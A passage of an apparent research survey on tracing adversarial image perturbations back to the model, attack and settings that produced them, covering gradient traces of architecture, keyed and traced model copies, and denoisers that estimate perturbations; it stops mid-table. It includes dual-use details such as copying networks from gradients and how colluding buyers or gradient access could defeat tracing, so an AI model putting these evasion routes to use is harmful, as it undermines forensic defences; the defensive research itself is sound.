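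There are also limits on what a fixed set of inputs can reveal. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that finitely many outputs can identify a network if its activation function is analytic, meaning roughly that its behaviour on any small stretch determines it everywhere. Tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, is analytic. ReLU is not, and the paper proves that no finite set of points can identify a ReLU network exactly. Three ReLU units can form a narrow bump that fits between any chosen points, so a network gives the same outputs at those points with or without the bump. The gradients there also match, because the bump is flat wherever it is zero. Enough random points can still identify a ReLU network approximately.

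Copying a model from its gradients can take millions of queries. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) surveys 25 studies that attack models through their explanations. One of these, MEGEX, copies a network from its gradients without any images of the kind the network was trained on. On CIFAR-10, it needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy and 20 million to reach 92%. A competing method that used only the network's outputs needed 20 million queries to reach 81%.

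### What a single perturbation can hold

All these methods rely on choosing the inputs and collecting precise numbers, but a forensic analyst has only the images the attacker used. Many units switch on or off between two unrelated photographs, so even exact gradients would differ by a sum over all those units instead of by one unit's weights. PGD computes gradients at neighbouring points, which is closer to what Milli and colleagues' search requires, but the final perturbation contains only the accumulated steps.

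The amount of data in a perturbation is a more basic limit. At one bit per value, an FGSM perturbation of a 32 by 32 colour image contains at most about 3,072 bits if no gradient entry is zero. Recording just the sign of each weight in a network with ten million weights would take ten million bits. That would require more than 3,200 perturbations, assuming none of them repeated any information, and recording each weight at 32 bits would require over 100,000. A PGD perturbation with a budget of 8 brightness levels, saved in whole levels, can take 17 values at each entry, which raises the maximum only to about 12,600 bits.

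Identifying one of the 135 designs in the dataset of Yao and colleagues takes only log₂ 135, or about 7 bits. A single perturbation has room for up to 3,072 bits, but it may contain much less information about the design. A random pattern of signs also has 3,072 bits and reveals nothing about any network. Most of a real perturbation depends on the particular image and weights, so the design can be identified only if it leaves a pattern that persists when both change.

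Yao and colleagues wrote that it "remains elusive" what information attacks carry about the model. Much of the evidence comes from research on *saliency maps*, pictures of the input gradient that researchers use to explain a network's decisions. These studies measure average properties of gradients and don't test whether someone could identify a network's architecture from one perturbation.

### Kernel size and fine detail

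Any image is a sum of waves. High-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, and low-frequency waves vary slowly across the whole image. In *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) measured how the energy of adversarial perturbations is split between high and low frequencies. They trained networks with kernels from 3 to 32 pixels wide on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. The smaller the kernel, the larger the share of energy at high frequencies, and the effect was stronger with three hidden layers than with one.

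Caro and colleagues explain this with the uncertainty principle for waves. A filter only 3 pixels wide cannot respond to only a narrow band of frequencies, because telling apart two waves of similar frequency takes more than 3 pixels. They prove that shrinking the kernels moves energy towards high frequencies in linear convolutional networks, but the evidence for nonlinear networks is experimental. Using the same kernel across the whole image also matters, since networks with equally small windows but separate weights at each position had clearly different spectra.

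This is the best direct evidence that kernel size leaves a trace in a perturbation. But the results are averages over several models, and the kernel sizes tested included 3 and 7 but not 5, the third size in Yao and colleagues' dataset. Adding depth shifts the frequencies in the same direction as shrinking the kernel, so a shallow network with small kernels might look much like a deeper one with larger kernels. The pattern also depends on the training data, and it was different on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes).

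The chain rule suggests that an input gradient may also carry a trace of kernel size, though none of these experiments measured it. The backward pass through a convolution spreads each gradient value from the layer above over a window as wide as the kernel. If those values were uncorrelated, the gradients at two pixels could be correlated only when the pixels were less than a kernel width apart, so the correlation would stop after 2, 4 and 6 pixels for kernels of width 3, 5 and 7. In a real network the values are themselves correlated, which would blur the cut-off, so the trace is only plausible.

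### Grids from strides and pooling

Classifiers shrink the image as they process it, for example with a convolution whose window moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example of how this affects the gradient. It applies a 2 by 2 kernel with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a 16 by 16 image with stride 2, then adds up the results. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient is −1 at the bottom right of each 2 by 2 block and 1 everywhere else. This grid depends only on the kernel and the stride, not on the image.

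Larger kernels overlap unevenly. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, a pixel away from the border is multiplied by one, two or four of the nine weights, depending on whether its row and column numbers are odd or even. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both contain 1 by 1 kernels with stride 2. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a kernel uses only a quarter of its input positions, so only those receive gradient through it. Other paths through the network can fill in the gaps before the gradient reaches the pixels.

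Max-pooling, the other common method, keeps the largest number in each small window. In the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to that number's position, whereas average-pooling spreads it evenly across the window. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) followed the gradient through a ResNet50 layer by layer and found that its high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step. A checkerboard pattern was visible there, and average-pooling reduced it. A VGG16 behaved similarly.

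Muzellec and colleagues then repeated the analysis on an untrained ResNet50 and found a similar trend. An untrained network has learned nothing from data, so neither the dataset nor trained weights can be responsible. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of architecture much better than comparisons between trained networks do. VGG networks shrink their images by max-pooling and ResNets mostly by strided convolutions, so it's plausible that the grids help a classifier distinguish the two families, though Muzellec and colleagues did not test this.

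They also did not test attacks, which may remove part of the grid. In the example of Herdt and colleagues, the grid is a pattern of gradient signs, so it would survive FGSM. If some pixels only have larger gradients because more weights apply to them, FGSM removes the difference by changing every pixel by the same amount, while an ℓ2 step would keep it.

Muzellec and colleagues also found that the gradient predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well after they filtered out the high frequencies. That would mean that the checkerboard can reveal a network's design while doing little to fool the network. However, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples cause the errors in convolutional networks. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the harmful high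 frequencies differ from the ones that pooling adds.

Skip connections, which let a ResNet's signal bypass some layers, may leave a different kind of trace. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) found that gradients at nearby inputs were as uncorrelated as white noise in a plain 50-layer network but kept some correlation in a 50-layer ResNet. PGD takes several steps close together, so its steps on a ResNet might point in more similar directions and add up to a different pattern. The contrast is probably weaker in Yao and colleagues' dataset, where the plain networks are VGG11 and VGG13, which are much shallower than 50 layers.

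### Activation functions and pruning

The activation function sets the values in the masks. For ReLU they are 0 and 1. A ReLU unit with negative input passes back no gradient, while tanh and ELU units still pass some, as *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) illustrates. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is largest at zero and tiny for strongly positive or negative inputs. ELU has slope 1 for positive inputs and α·eᶻ for negative ones, where α is a constant, usually 1. The slope is continuous at zero only when α is 1, as *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) notes.

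The two-unit network shows what a change of activation function does when the weights stay the same:

| Activation | Gradient at (1, 0) | Gradient at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (−1, −5) | (−3, −1) |
| ELU with α = 1 | (−1, −5) | (−2.73, −1.54) |
| tanh | (0.81, −1.69) | (−1.12, −0.70) |

With tanh, the first entry of the gradient at (1, 0) changes sign. The second unit's input there is 3, where tanh is almost flat, so that unit contributes very little and the first unit determines the sign. An FGSM perturbation at this point would therefore differ between ReLU and tanh. ELU produces the same signs as ReLU at both points, which suggests these two would be harder to tell apart.

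A two-unit example doesn't establish anything about a trained image network, and a network trained with tanh would end up with different weights from one trained with ReLU. The chain rule shows that the activation function changes the gradient, but only experiments can show whether it leaves a pattern common to many images and many trained networks. The measurements of frequency and pooling don't answer that question.

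Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, measured how pruning a ResNet-18 affects the concentration of its input gradient. They removed between 10% and 70% of the weights, retraining the network as they went, and its accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equally large gradients and approaches 1 if a few pixels account for nearly all of the gradient. Pruning raised the index, which for plain gradients peaked at around 10% pruning and then levelled off.

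A pruned network's gradient therefore differs on average from an unpruned network's. But the Gini index levels off, which makes it hard to distinguish 37.5% from 62.5% pruning, the two pruned levels in Yao and colleagues' dataset, by this measure. The index also measures only the sizes of the entries. Every entry in an FGSM perturbation has the same size, apart from clipping, so its Gini index is 0 whatever the source model, and any trace of pruning must be in the arrangement of the signs.

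### Patches in vision transformers

Yao and colleagues' source models are all convolutional, but vision transformers probably leave the most visible mark of any design. A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches and multiplies each one by the same weight matrix E. By the chain rule, the gradient inside patch p is Eᵀgₚ, where gₚ is the gradient passed back from the rest of the network for that patch. The common ViT-B/16 splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the gradient in each patch is a weighted sum of the same patterns, the rows of E.

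Deng and Zhou (2024), in *One Pixel is All I Need*, summed the gradients of vision transformers over 1,000 photographs and, separately, over 1,000 images of random noise. The sums showed a clear patch grid, with larger values at the centre of each patch than at its edges. By eye, they also saw patch outlines in adversarial examples they made for these models. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found a visible patch structure in gradient-based maps from ViT-B/16 and attributes it to the patch step. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports, without measuring it, that Swin, a transformer that compares patches only within local windows, has a finer texture that lines up with those windows.

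Perturbations for transformers also seem to contain less fine detail than those for convolutional networks. Caro and colleagues find less high-frequency bias in transformers, and *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation* reports that low and middle frequencies are the effective ones against them. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022), an attack on the phase of an image's frequency components distorted mainly high frequencies for ResNet50 and low ones for the other models. But *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) showed that the typical frequencies of perturbations depend on the dataset as well as the architecture.

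An analyst therefore can't conclude much from fine detail in a perturbation alone. A 16-pixel grid is better evidence, because the contents of a photograph wouldn't normally line up with one. However, JPEG compression leaves its own grid of 8-pixel blocks, and every second block edge can coincide with a patch edge.

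## 2019 to 2023: the first attempts to trace an attack to its source model

The earliest attempt came from work on stopping attacks from transferring. Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Sitatapatra*, imagined a firm that puts the same vision network in cheap home cameras and in cameras for bank vaults. An attacker could buy a home camera, compute adversarial examples on it and use them against the bank. Shumailov and colleagues gave each copy of the network a secret key that changed how it processed images, so that an attack on one copy would be less likely to work on another. While testing this, they noticed that they could often tell which copy an attack came from.

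### Copies with secret keys

A key in Sitatapatra consists of a polynomial f and a threshold t. The network applies f to its activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), and training penalises every activation a for which f(a) is above t. After training, clean images rarely produce these activations, so any that appear set off an alarm. The key also seeds random numbers between 0 and 1 that scale each layer's channels (the outputs of its separate filters), which makes the copies' gradients differ more.

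For the attribution test, Shumailov and colleagues attacked copies with four different keys. The attacks included FGSM, CW and DeepFool, which approximates the smallest change that moves an image across the network's decision boundary. They then trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, to identify the key from an attacked image. They used 5,000 images for training and 10,000 others for testing.

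The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often the classifier was right when it named a key with the share of that key's images it found. Random guessing would score about 0.25. The allowed ranges come from solving each inequality for non-negative activations, since ReLU never outputs a negative number.

| Key | Activations allowed | F1, FGSM only | F1, all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1a² − a + 2 < 3 | 0 to 10.9 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
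| a² − 22a + 120 < 10 | 7.7 to 14.3 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 2a² + 3a + 5 < 6 | 0 to 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| 2a² + 4a + 5 < 6 | 0 to 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Overall | | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The last two keys allow almost the same narrow range, and the classifier probably confused the two. Shumailov and colleagues deliberately made the copies differ, so the scores of 0.90 are weak evidence about unaltered networks.

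The classifier did much worse once DeepFool and CW images were added to the test. When it attributed an image to one of the two copies with distinctive keys, it was still right 81% to 85% of the time, but it missed over 70% of the images that came from those copies.

Shumailov and colleagues remarked that large, coarse attacks were easier to attribute. This is an early hint that perturbation strength matters, but they compared FGSM with a mixture of attacks, not weak FGSM with strong FGSM. They also don't give perturbation sizes for this test. In their transfer tests on CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations was below 1 for DeepFool, about 7 for FGSM at ε = 0.15, and 10 to 18 for CW. If the attribution test used similar settings, size alone can't explain why FGSM was easier to attribute than the mixture.

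Perturbation strength had a clearer effect on the alarms. With two ResNet18 copies, one copy's alarm flagged 1% of the FGSM images computed on the other at ε = 0.02 and 93% at ε = 0.15. But an alarm only shows that an image is suspicious, not which copy was used to compute it.

Each key also requires training another network. Shumailov and colleagues thought a mass-market vendor might manage a separate key for each of several dozen families of devices, but not for every cheap camera.

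### Three ordinary networks

DARPA justified its Reverse Engineering of Deceptions programme by arguing that defenders often do not know which tools were used in an attack or who used them, and that recovering the tools may help identify the people. The programme's description includes deceiving a model during training as well as attacking it afterwards.

Dotter, Xie and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had the same goal and cited the programme in *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021). They compared the problem to attributing a computer intrusion, where analysts recognise a group of hackers by its habits and malware. They wanted to know whether they could identify the attack algorithm, its settings or the source model's architecture from an attacked image.

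They trained an AlexNet (an early convolutional network), a VGG16 and a ResNet50 from scratch, once on CIFAR-10 and once on MNIST. They attacked each network with FGSM, DeepFool and CW and kept only the images that fooled it. A small convolutional network then predicted the source model from the attacked image, without access to the clean original. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

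| Attack | Source model named correctly, CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CW ℓ2 | 50% | 99% |
| DeepFool ℓ2 | 60% | 84% |
| DeepFool ℓ∞ | 60% | 100% |
| FGSM ℓ2 | 70% | 87% |
| FGSM ℓ∞ | 83% | 99% |

Dotter and colleagues left the gap between the two datasets for later work to explain. It probably arises because most of an MNIST image is plain black, so the perturbation appears almost by itself, while in a CIFAR-10 photograph the classifier has to separate the perturbation from the picture's own texture.

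The classifier may also have relied on the size of the perturbations rather than their pattern. DeepFool and CW stop at whatever size is enough to fool the network, so a network that is harder to fool gets larger perturbations, and a classifier could identify it from the amount of noise alone. Dotter and colleagues tried to rule this out by grouping images with perturbations of similar size, but the groups had such uneven numbers of images from each class that the researchers could draw no conclusion. This is less of a concern for FGSM if all three networks shared the same ε. FGSM also gave the best results on CIFAR-10.

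The experiment used only one trained network per architecture on each dataset, so it can't separate traces of the architecture from traces of the particular weights. A second VGG16 trained from a different random initialization might have looked like a fourth class.

Classifiers had mixed success at identifying attack settings. On CIFAR-10, a classifier picked the right one of three FGSM ℓ∞ strengths 67% to 70% of the time, but for DeepFool ℓ2 it did no better than guessing. On MNIST, it scored exactly 32% on the FGSM ℓ∞ strengths for all three source models. This is odd, because a change of 0.03 on a black background looks quite different from a change of 0.2, so the classifier may have failed to train.

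Dotter and colleagues expected their method to fail if an attacker computed the perturbation on several networks at once, which fits Liu and colleagues' results on transfer from several networks. Dotter and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker with access to the attribution classifier could design images to mislead it. The classifier also had no "unknown" option for attacks from a fourth architecture.

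### ResNet50 or VGG16, at several strengths

In *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021) ran a better test of perturbation strength by varying it for the same attack on the same network. They attacked ImageNet photographs using pretrained ResNet50 and VGG16 networks, each time aiming for a random wrong label. FGSM moved the pixels by 1 or 3 brightness levels, and PGD took 8 or 16 steps of 1 or 3 levels. The 12 combinations of network and attack setting, plus clean photographs, made 13 classes, and they trained another ResNet50 to tell them apart.

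Without any preprocessing, this classifier gave FGSM images from ResNet50 exactly the right label 76% of the time at a step of 1 and 98% at a step of 3. For VGG16 the figures were 70% and 85%. An answer with the right network but the wrong attack setting counts as a mistake here. Adding up the answers for each network, whatever the setting, shows how well the classifier identified the source model:

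| FGSM images from | Called ResNet50 | Called VGG16 | Called clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, step of 1 | 77% | 21% | 3% |
| ResNet50, step of 3 | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| VGG16, step of 1 | 2% | 74% | 24% |
| VGG16, step of 3 | 1% | 98% | 1% |

The larger step made both networks easier to identify, but for different reasons. With VGG16, the classifier's main mistake at a step of 1 was to classify attacked images as clean, and it rarely named the wrong network, so the larger step mostly helped it detect the attack. With ResNet50, the classifier usually detected the weak attack but often attributed it to VGG16, so the larger step helped it tell the networks apart. For all four PGD settings, it named the right network at least 99% of the time.

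Goebel and colleagues also tried two kinds of preprocessing from image forensics. A Laplacian filter replaces each pixel with the sum of its eight neighbours minus eight times the pixel itself, which gives zero in flat areas and large values where there is fine detail. A co-occurrence matrix counts how often each pair of brightness values appears in neighbouring pixels, but doesn't record where in the picture. The table shows how often the classifier then attributed a PGD attack to the wrong network.

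| PGD steps | Laplacian: ResNet50 called VGG16 | Laplacian: VGG16 called ResNet50 | Co-occurrence: ResNet50 called VGG16 | Co-occurrence: VGG16 called ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps of 1 | 0% | 30% | 15% | 13% |
| 8 steps of 3 | 23% | 18% | 7% | 9% |
| 16 steps of 1 | 44% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| 16 steps of 3 | 62% | 23% | 1% | 0% |

With co-occurrence matrices, stronger PGD attacks were easier to trace. With the Laplacian filter, attacks on ResNet50 became harder to trace as they got stronger, while attacks on VGG16 showed no steady trend. Averaged over the two networks, the Laplacian version attributed 15% of images to the wrong network at the weakest setting and 42%, close to chance, at the strongest.

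The classifier trained on filtered images probably learned a rule that happened to fail on strong attacks. Strong perturbations probably don't carry less information about the source, since the classifier without preprocessing made almost no errors on the same attacks. The Laplacian filter destroys very little of that information. It removes the picture's average brightness, but apart from effects at the borders, one could in principle recover everything else. Goebel and colleagues give only one confusion matrix per method, so it's hard to know whether a second training run would have failed in the same way.

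Preprocessing made attacked images easier to detect but their source model harder to identify. For telling attacked images from clean ones, mean average precision (a score where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.92 to 0.96 with the Laplacian filter and 0.97 with co-occurrence matrices. For separating clean images, ResNet50 attacks and VGG16 attacks, it fell from 0.93 to 0.83 with the filter and 0.87 with the matrices.

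As in the MITRE experiment, there was only one trained network for each design. ResNet50 and VGG16 differ in depth, pooling, skip connections and weights, and any of these differences could have produced the trace.

Dotter et al. and Goebel et al. each believed their work was the first of its kind. Yao et al. later wrote that efforts to explore what information perturbations carry had been limited. That is fair, but by then at least three groups had inferred something about the source model from attacked images, and two of them had used ordinary network designs.

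### Planting a trace in every copy

In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users*, Zhang, Tann and Chang (2021) proposed that a company selling a model give each buyer a different copy so that attacks wouldn't spread between copies. The seller makes every copy and can record how they differ, so it has information that most investigators lack. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the seller could also use these records to trace an adversarial example to the copy that produced it, and that the risk of exposure might deter attackers.

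Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, built a system of this kind. Copy i adds the output of a small extra network, the *tracer* Tᵢ, to the output of a classifier C that all the copies share:

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α · Tᵢ(x)

The weight α is small, between 0.05 and 0.15 in the main tests. Fang and colleagues trained the tracer to be very sensitive to small changes in an image. They compared its outputs for each image with and without slight noise, and pushed the two outputs towards an angle of 75° to each other. An attacker looking for the easiest way to change the copy's answer will therefore tend to exploit the tracer.

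All the tracers use the same trained network, with its outputs in a different order for each copy. A perturbation that raises the score for "cat" through one copy's tracer will therefore raise the score for a different class in another copy.

To trace an attacked image without the clean original, the investigator runs it through every copy. In each copy, the label with the highest score is probably the one the attacker produced, and the runner-up is probably the true label. The investigator then checks how much that copy's tracer favours the first label over the second, and picks the copy with the largest difference.

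Fang and colleagues assumed that buyers can see only the label a copy outputs, so they tested only query-based attacks. With five copies and α = 0.15, they found the right copy 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the copies lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. At α = 0.05, tracing accuracy ranged from 70% to 97%. It was often lowest for SurFree, an attack that follows the shape of the decision boundary. The other three attacks estimate the gradient from queries, which Fang and colleagues think makes them more susceptible to the tracer.

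Most of the tracing accuracy came from the planted fragility. When Fang and colleagues trained the tracer with an angle of 15° instead of 75°, accuracy in one test fell from 98% to 32%.

Investigators care most about images that fooled someone else's copy of the model, and the overall figures can obscure how well tracing works on them. In one test with α = 0.15, only 108 of 1,000 adversarial examples fooled any other copy, and Fang and colleagues traced 75% of those. They traced all 892 of the others, bringing the overall rate to 97%. With a different query-based attack, 342 of 1,000 examples fooled another copy, and they traced 94% of those.

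Two buyers can also work together to find an image that fools both of their copies. Such an image relies less on either tracer, and this attack reduced tracing accuracy from 98% to 50%. Fang and colleagues restored accuracy to 97.5% by giving each copy its own version of C and training the versions so that their gradients pointed in different directions.

Cheng, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example*, put the mark in the input instead. Each copy sets its own secret, random selection of pixel values to zero before processing the image. The chain rule shows why this leaves a trace. Let m be a mask with a 1 for every value the copy blanks out and a 0 elsewhere, and let g be the gradient the rest of the network passes back. The input gradient is then

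∇ₓL = (1 − m) · g

with matching entries multiplied together, so it is exactly zero wherever the copy blanks out a value. FGSM leaves those values alone, because the sign of zero is zero. Query-based attacks only estimate the gradient, so they change these values too, but usually by less than the others.

Hu, Cheng and Dou (2024), in *Identification of Collusive Adversaries from a Single Adversarial Example*, a student project in Hong Kong, explain how the investigator uses this. For each copy j, they compute an *innocence score*, the average size of the perturbation over the values that copy blanks out:

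sⱼ = Σ mⱼ|δ| / Σ mⱼ

The copy with the lowest score is the most likely source. Computing the score requires the true perturbation and therefore the clean original, although Cheng and colleagues also devised a method that works without it. To avoid training every copy in full, the seller retrains only the first layers of each and uses the same remaining layers in all of them. The demonstration code published with *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* uses 50 copies.

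Hu and colleagues made ten copies of a model, each with a mask that blanked out about half the values. They traced single attackers to the copy they had used 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On CIFAR-10, the masks lowered accuracy on clean images by about two percentage points for ResNet18 copies but by ten for VGG16 copies.

The same masks can be used to identify two attackers who combine their images, for example by averaging them. A value is then likely to stay almost unchanged only if both copies blank it out. Hu and colleagues therefore scored each of the 45 possible pairs of copies, using only the values that both copies blank out. They correctly identified both attackers 56% to 85% of the time, depending on the dataset, the network and the attack. Tracing was harder with three attackers and easier with several adversarial examples from the same group.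 The method requires knowing the number of attackers.

Hu and colleagues assumed that clients could only query their copies. A client that could compute gradients could find the mask by seeing where they are zero. It could then change the blanked-out values too, which would raise its innocence score without affecting its own copy.

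## 2021 to 2023: recovering the perturbation from the attacked image

Hu and colleagues compute their innocence scores from the true perturbation, so they need the clean original. An investigator usually has only the attacked image, where the picture's detail hides the perturbation. An attack with a budget of 8 brightness levels changes each pixel value by at most 8, while neighbouring pixels across an edge can easily differ by 100.

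If D is a procedure that cleans the attacked image x', the estimated perturbation is

δ̂ = x' − D(x')

Suppose the cleaned picture differs from the original by an error e, so that D(x') = x + e. Since x' = x + δ, the estimate becomes

δ̂ = δ − e

Every error in the cleaning therefore ends up in the estimate. An error of 3 levels per value would be hard to see in a photograph and would barely distort the estimate of a 16-level perturbation, but it would overwhelm a 1-level perturbation.

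Subtraction adds no information about the attack, because the estimate is computed from x' alone. A classifier given x' could in principle learn to compute the same estimate internally. In practice, classifiers often learn better when given the estimate, probably because the cleaning step already contains information about what clean images look like.

### A denoiser that must reproduce the wrong label

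Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained a neural network to remove the perturbation from attacked images. They attacked ImageNet photographs with FGSM, PGD and CW on five networks and collected 3,000 successful attacks for each of the 15 combinations of method and network. FGSM budgets ranged from 1 to 20 levels and PGD budgets from 1 to 40.

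When Gong and colleagues trained a denoiser to match the original image's pixels, the attacked network gave the cleaned image the same label as the original only 42.8% of the time. A likely reason is that very small perturbations can fool a network, as Liu and colleagues found, so a denoiser could remove most of a 10-level perturbation and still leave enough to cause the error. The estimated perturbation would then be missing the part left in the image.

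Gong and colleagues therefore made the denoiser match labels as well. In each training step, it cleans x' to get x̂, and subtraction gives the estimate δ̂. They add this estimate to the true original, which they have during training. A fixed VGG19, written f, then classifies all the images, and the loss is

average |x̂ − x| + λ · [ CE(f(x̂), f(x)) + CE(f(x + δ̂), f(x')) ]

CE is cross-entropy, which here measures how far apart two predictions are, and λ is 0.025. The first CE term pushes the cleaned image towards the original's label. The second pushes the estimated perturbation towards causing the same wrong answer as the real perturbation.

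They also cropped and padded the training images, or pasted a rectangle from one image into another. Applying either operation identically to x and x' preserves the difference between them, whereas blurring would distort it. For the label terms, they used only altered pairs that VGG19 still classified as before.

The table compares four denoisers. Denoised Smoothing, an earlier method, matches the clean image's label but not the attacked image's.

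| Denoiser | Pixel error (ℓ2) | Cleaned image gets the original's label | Estimate causes the attack's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels only | 9.3 | 42.8% | 72.0% |
| Pixels only, with altered images | 8.9 | 47.6% | 73.4% |
| Denoised Smoothing | 19.2 | 86.6% | 72.5% |
| Full method | 13.0 | 85.7% | 80.4% |

The label terms account for most of the improvement, but they increase the pixel error. This is clearest on CIFAR-10 images attacked by PGD with a budget of 8 levels, which the denoiser had not seen in training. The full method's cleaned images were an average L2 distance of 1.52 from the originals, close to the maximum of 1.74 for a perturbation with that budget. The estimated perturbations still caused the same wrong label as the actual ones 99.6% of the time.

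An estimate can therefore have the same effect as the true perturbation without closely resembling it. Choi and colleagues likewise inferred attackers that behaved like the real ones without matching them, and defences based on these inferred attackers gave about 90% to 100% of the benefit of knowing the true attacker. But the exact pattern matters for identifying a source model. The label terms might add traces of VGG19 to the estimate, because they reward changes that VGG19 responds to. Replacing VGG19 with ResNet50 hardly changed the label scores, but that doesn't show whether the patterns stayed the same.

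Gong and colleagues also tried a simpler method, attacking the image again until it returned to its true class. This requires knowing the true class, the network and the budget. Even with all three, it increased the average distance from the original images from 20.6 to between 22.7 and 27.6, whereas the denoiser reduced it to 11.7 on the same images. The perturbation estimates from the repeated attack caused the original attack's wrong label at most 7.2% of the time.

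The denoiser worked better on some unfamiliar attacks than others. Its estimated perturbations produced the same wrong label as the real ones 88% of the time for AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, 63% for an attack on the network's internal representations, and 37.5% for an attack that limits how far brightness moves across the picture. When the attacker knew the denoiser and designed the perturbation to survive it, the cleaned image got the original image's label only 36% of the time.

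In one example, they used the estimates to match a new attack to known ones. They took a PGD image computed on AlexNet, which was not among the five training networks, and cleaned it. They then attacked the cleaned image in each known way and compared the estimated perturbations by cosine similarity. The closest match was PGD on VGG19, which, like AlexNet, has no skip connections. But VGG19 had also guided the denoiser's training, which may have made this match more likely. Cosine similarity is also an unreliable basis for a match, as Mądry and colleagues' repeated PGD runs showed.

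### Training the estimator on attack names

In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) tried to identify which algorithm had produced an attacked image. They attacked four networks on CIFAR-10 and four on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 by 64 pixel images, using PGD, DeepFool, two versions of CW, and a patch attack that changes only a small region of the image.

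The REDRL system trains two networks together. The first reconstructs the clean image and has no skip connections, so that it can't pass the perturbation straight through. The second, a ResNet18, uses the attacked image and the estimated perturbation to classify the input by attack type or as clean. The training loss compares the reconstruction's pixels, label and VGG16 features with those of the original. It also includes the ResNet18's classification error, which trains the reconstructor too.

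On CIFAR-10, a classifier given only the attacked image was right 57.5% of the time. Adding the true perturbation raised this to 94.2%, and adding the estimate did equally well. Tiny ImageNet was harder:

| Tiny ImageNet | Image only | With true perturbation | With estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.5% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| PGD | 88.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Patch | 73.8% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| DeepFool | 53.2% | 64.0% | 75.3% |
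| CW ℓ2 | 28.0% | 96.4% | 66.3% |
| CW ℓ∞ | 24.2% | 92.7% | 57.7% |
| Overall | 59.4% | 95.7% | 85.5% |

For DeepFool, the estimate worked better than the true perturbation. This is possible because the reconstructor is trained to produce estimates that the classifier can recognise, whether or not they are faithful. The results are good evidence that an attacked image contains enough information to identify the algorithm, but weaker evidence that REDRL recovers the perturbation. The attack names and pixel matching were enough for most of the accuracy, since removing the label and feature terms lowered it by about four percentage points on each dataset.

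The reconstructions were also much better on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, cleaning PGD images raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 2% to 91%, close to its 94% on clean images. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 0.3% to 38%, compared with 65% on clean images. Souri and colleagues think the greater variety of pictures in Tiny ImageNet made its clean images harder to model.

Souri and colleagues published a later version of the work as *Identifying Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2024). Their conference poster lists the same five attacks and the same four-part method.

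Work on speech suggests instead using an estimator only for testing. In *AdvEst*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) attacked a speaker-recognition network and trained a denoiser to recover the clean recordings. A classifier trained and tested on attacked recordings identified the attack 92.2% of the time, and one trained and tested on estimated perturbations did slightly worse, at 90.8%. A classifier trained on true perturbations and tested on estimates reached 96.3%, the same as one trained and tested on true perturbations. An investigator can also train on true perturbations, because anyone who generates training attacks has the clean originals.

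### JPEG residues and small budgets

Nicholson and Emanuele estimated the perturbation with JPEG compression instead of a neural network. JPEG usually rounds a picture's high-frequency components most coarsely, so subtracting the compressed image from the attacked one leaves mostly fine detail.

FGSM and PGD perturbations that are small overall can still stand out in an image's fine detail. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, measured how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels in a standard test photograph of peppers. At a budget of 16 levels, FGSM raised this measure four- to fivefold and PGD roughly doubled it. A smooth perturbation of the same amplitude changed it by less than 1%. These results come from only one photograph.

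Nicholson and Emanuele's 17 classes were four attacks at four strengths each (FGSM, ℓ∞ PGD, ℓ2 PGD and the query-based Square), plus a patch attack with no strength setting. They ran every attack on one ResNet50. Random guessing would identify the class 6% of the time. They also tried compressed sensing, which keeps a random subset of the pixels and rebuilds the picture from as few waves as possible. Later they added four weaker ℓ2 PGD attacks, for a total of 21 classes.

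| Classifier's input | 17 classes | With weaker ℓ2 attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| True perturbation | 99.4% | 97.2% |
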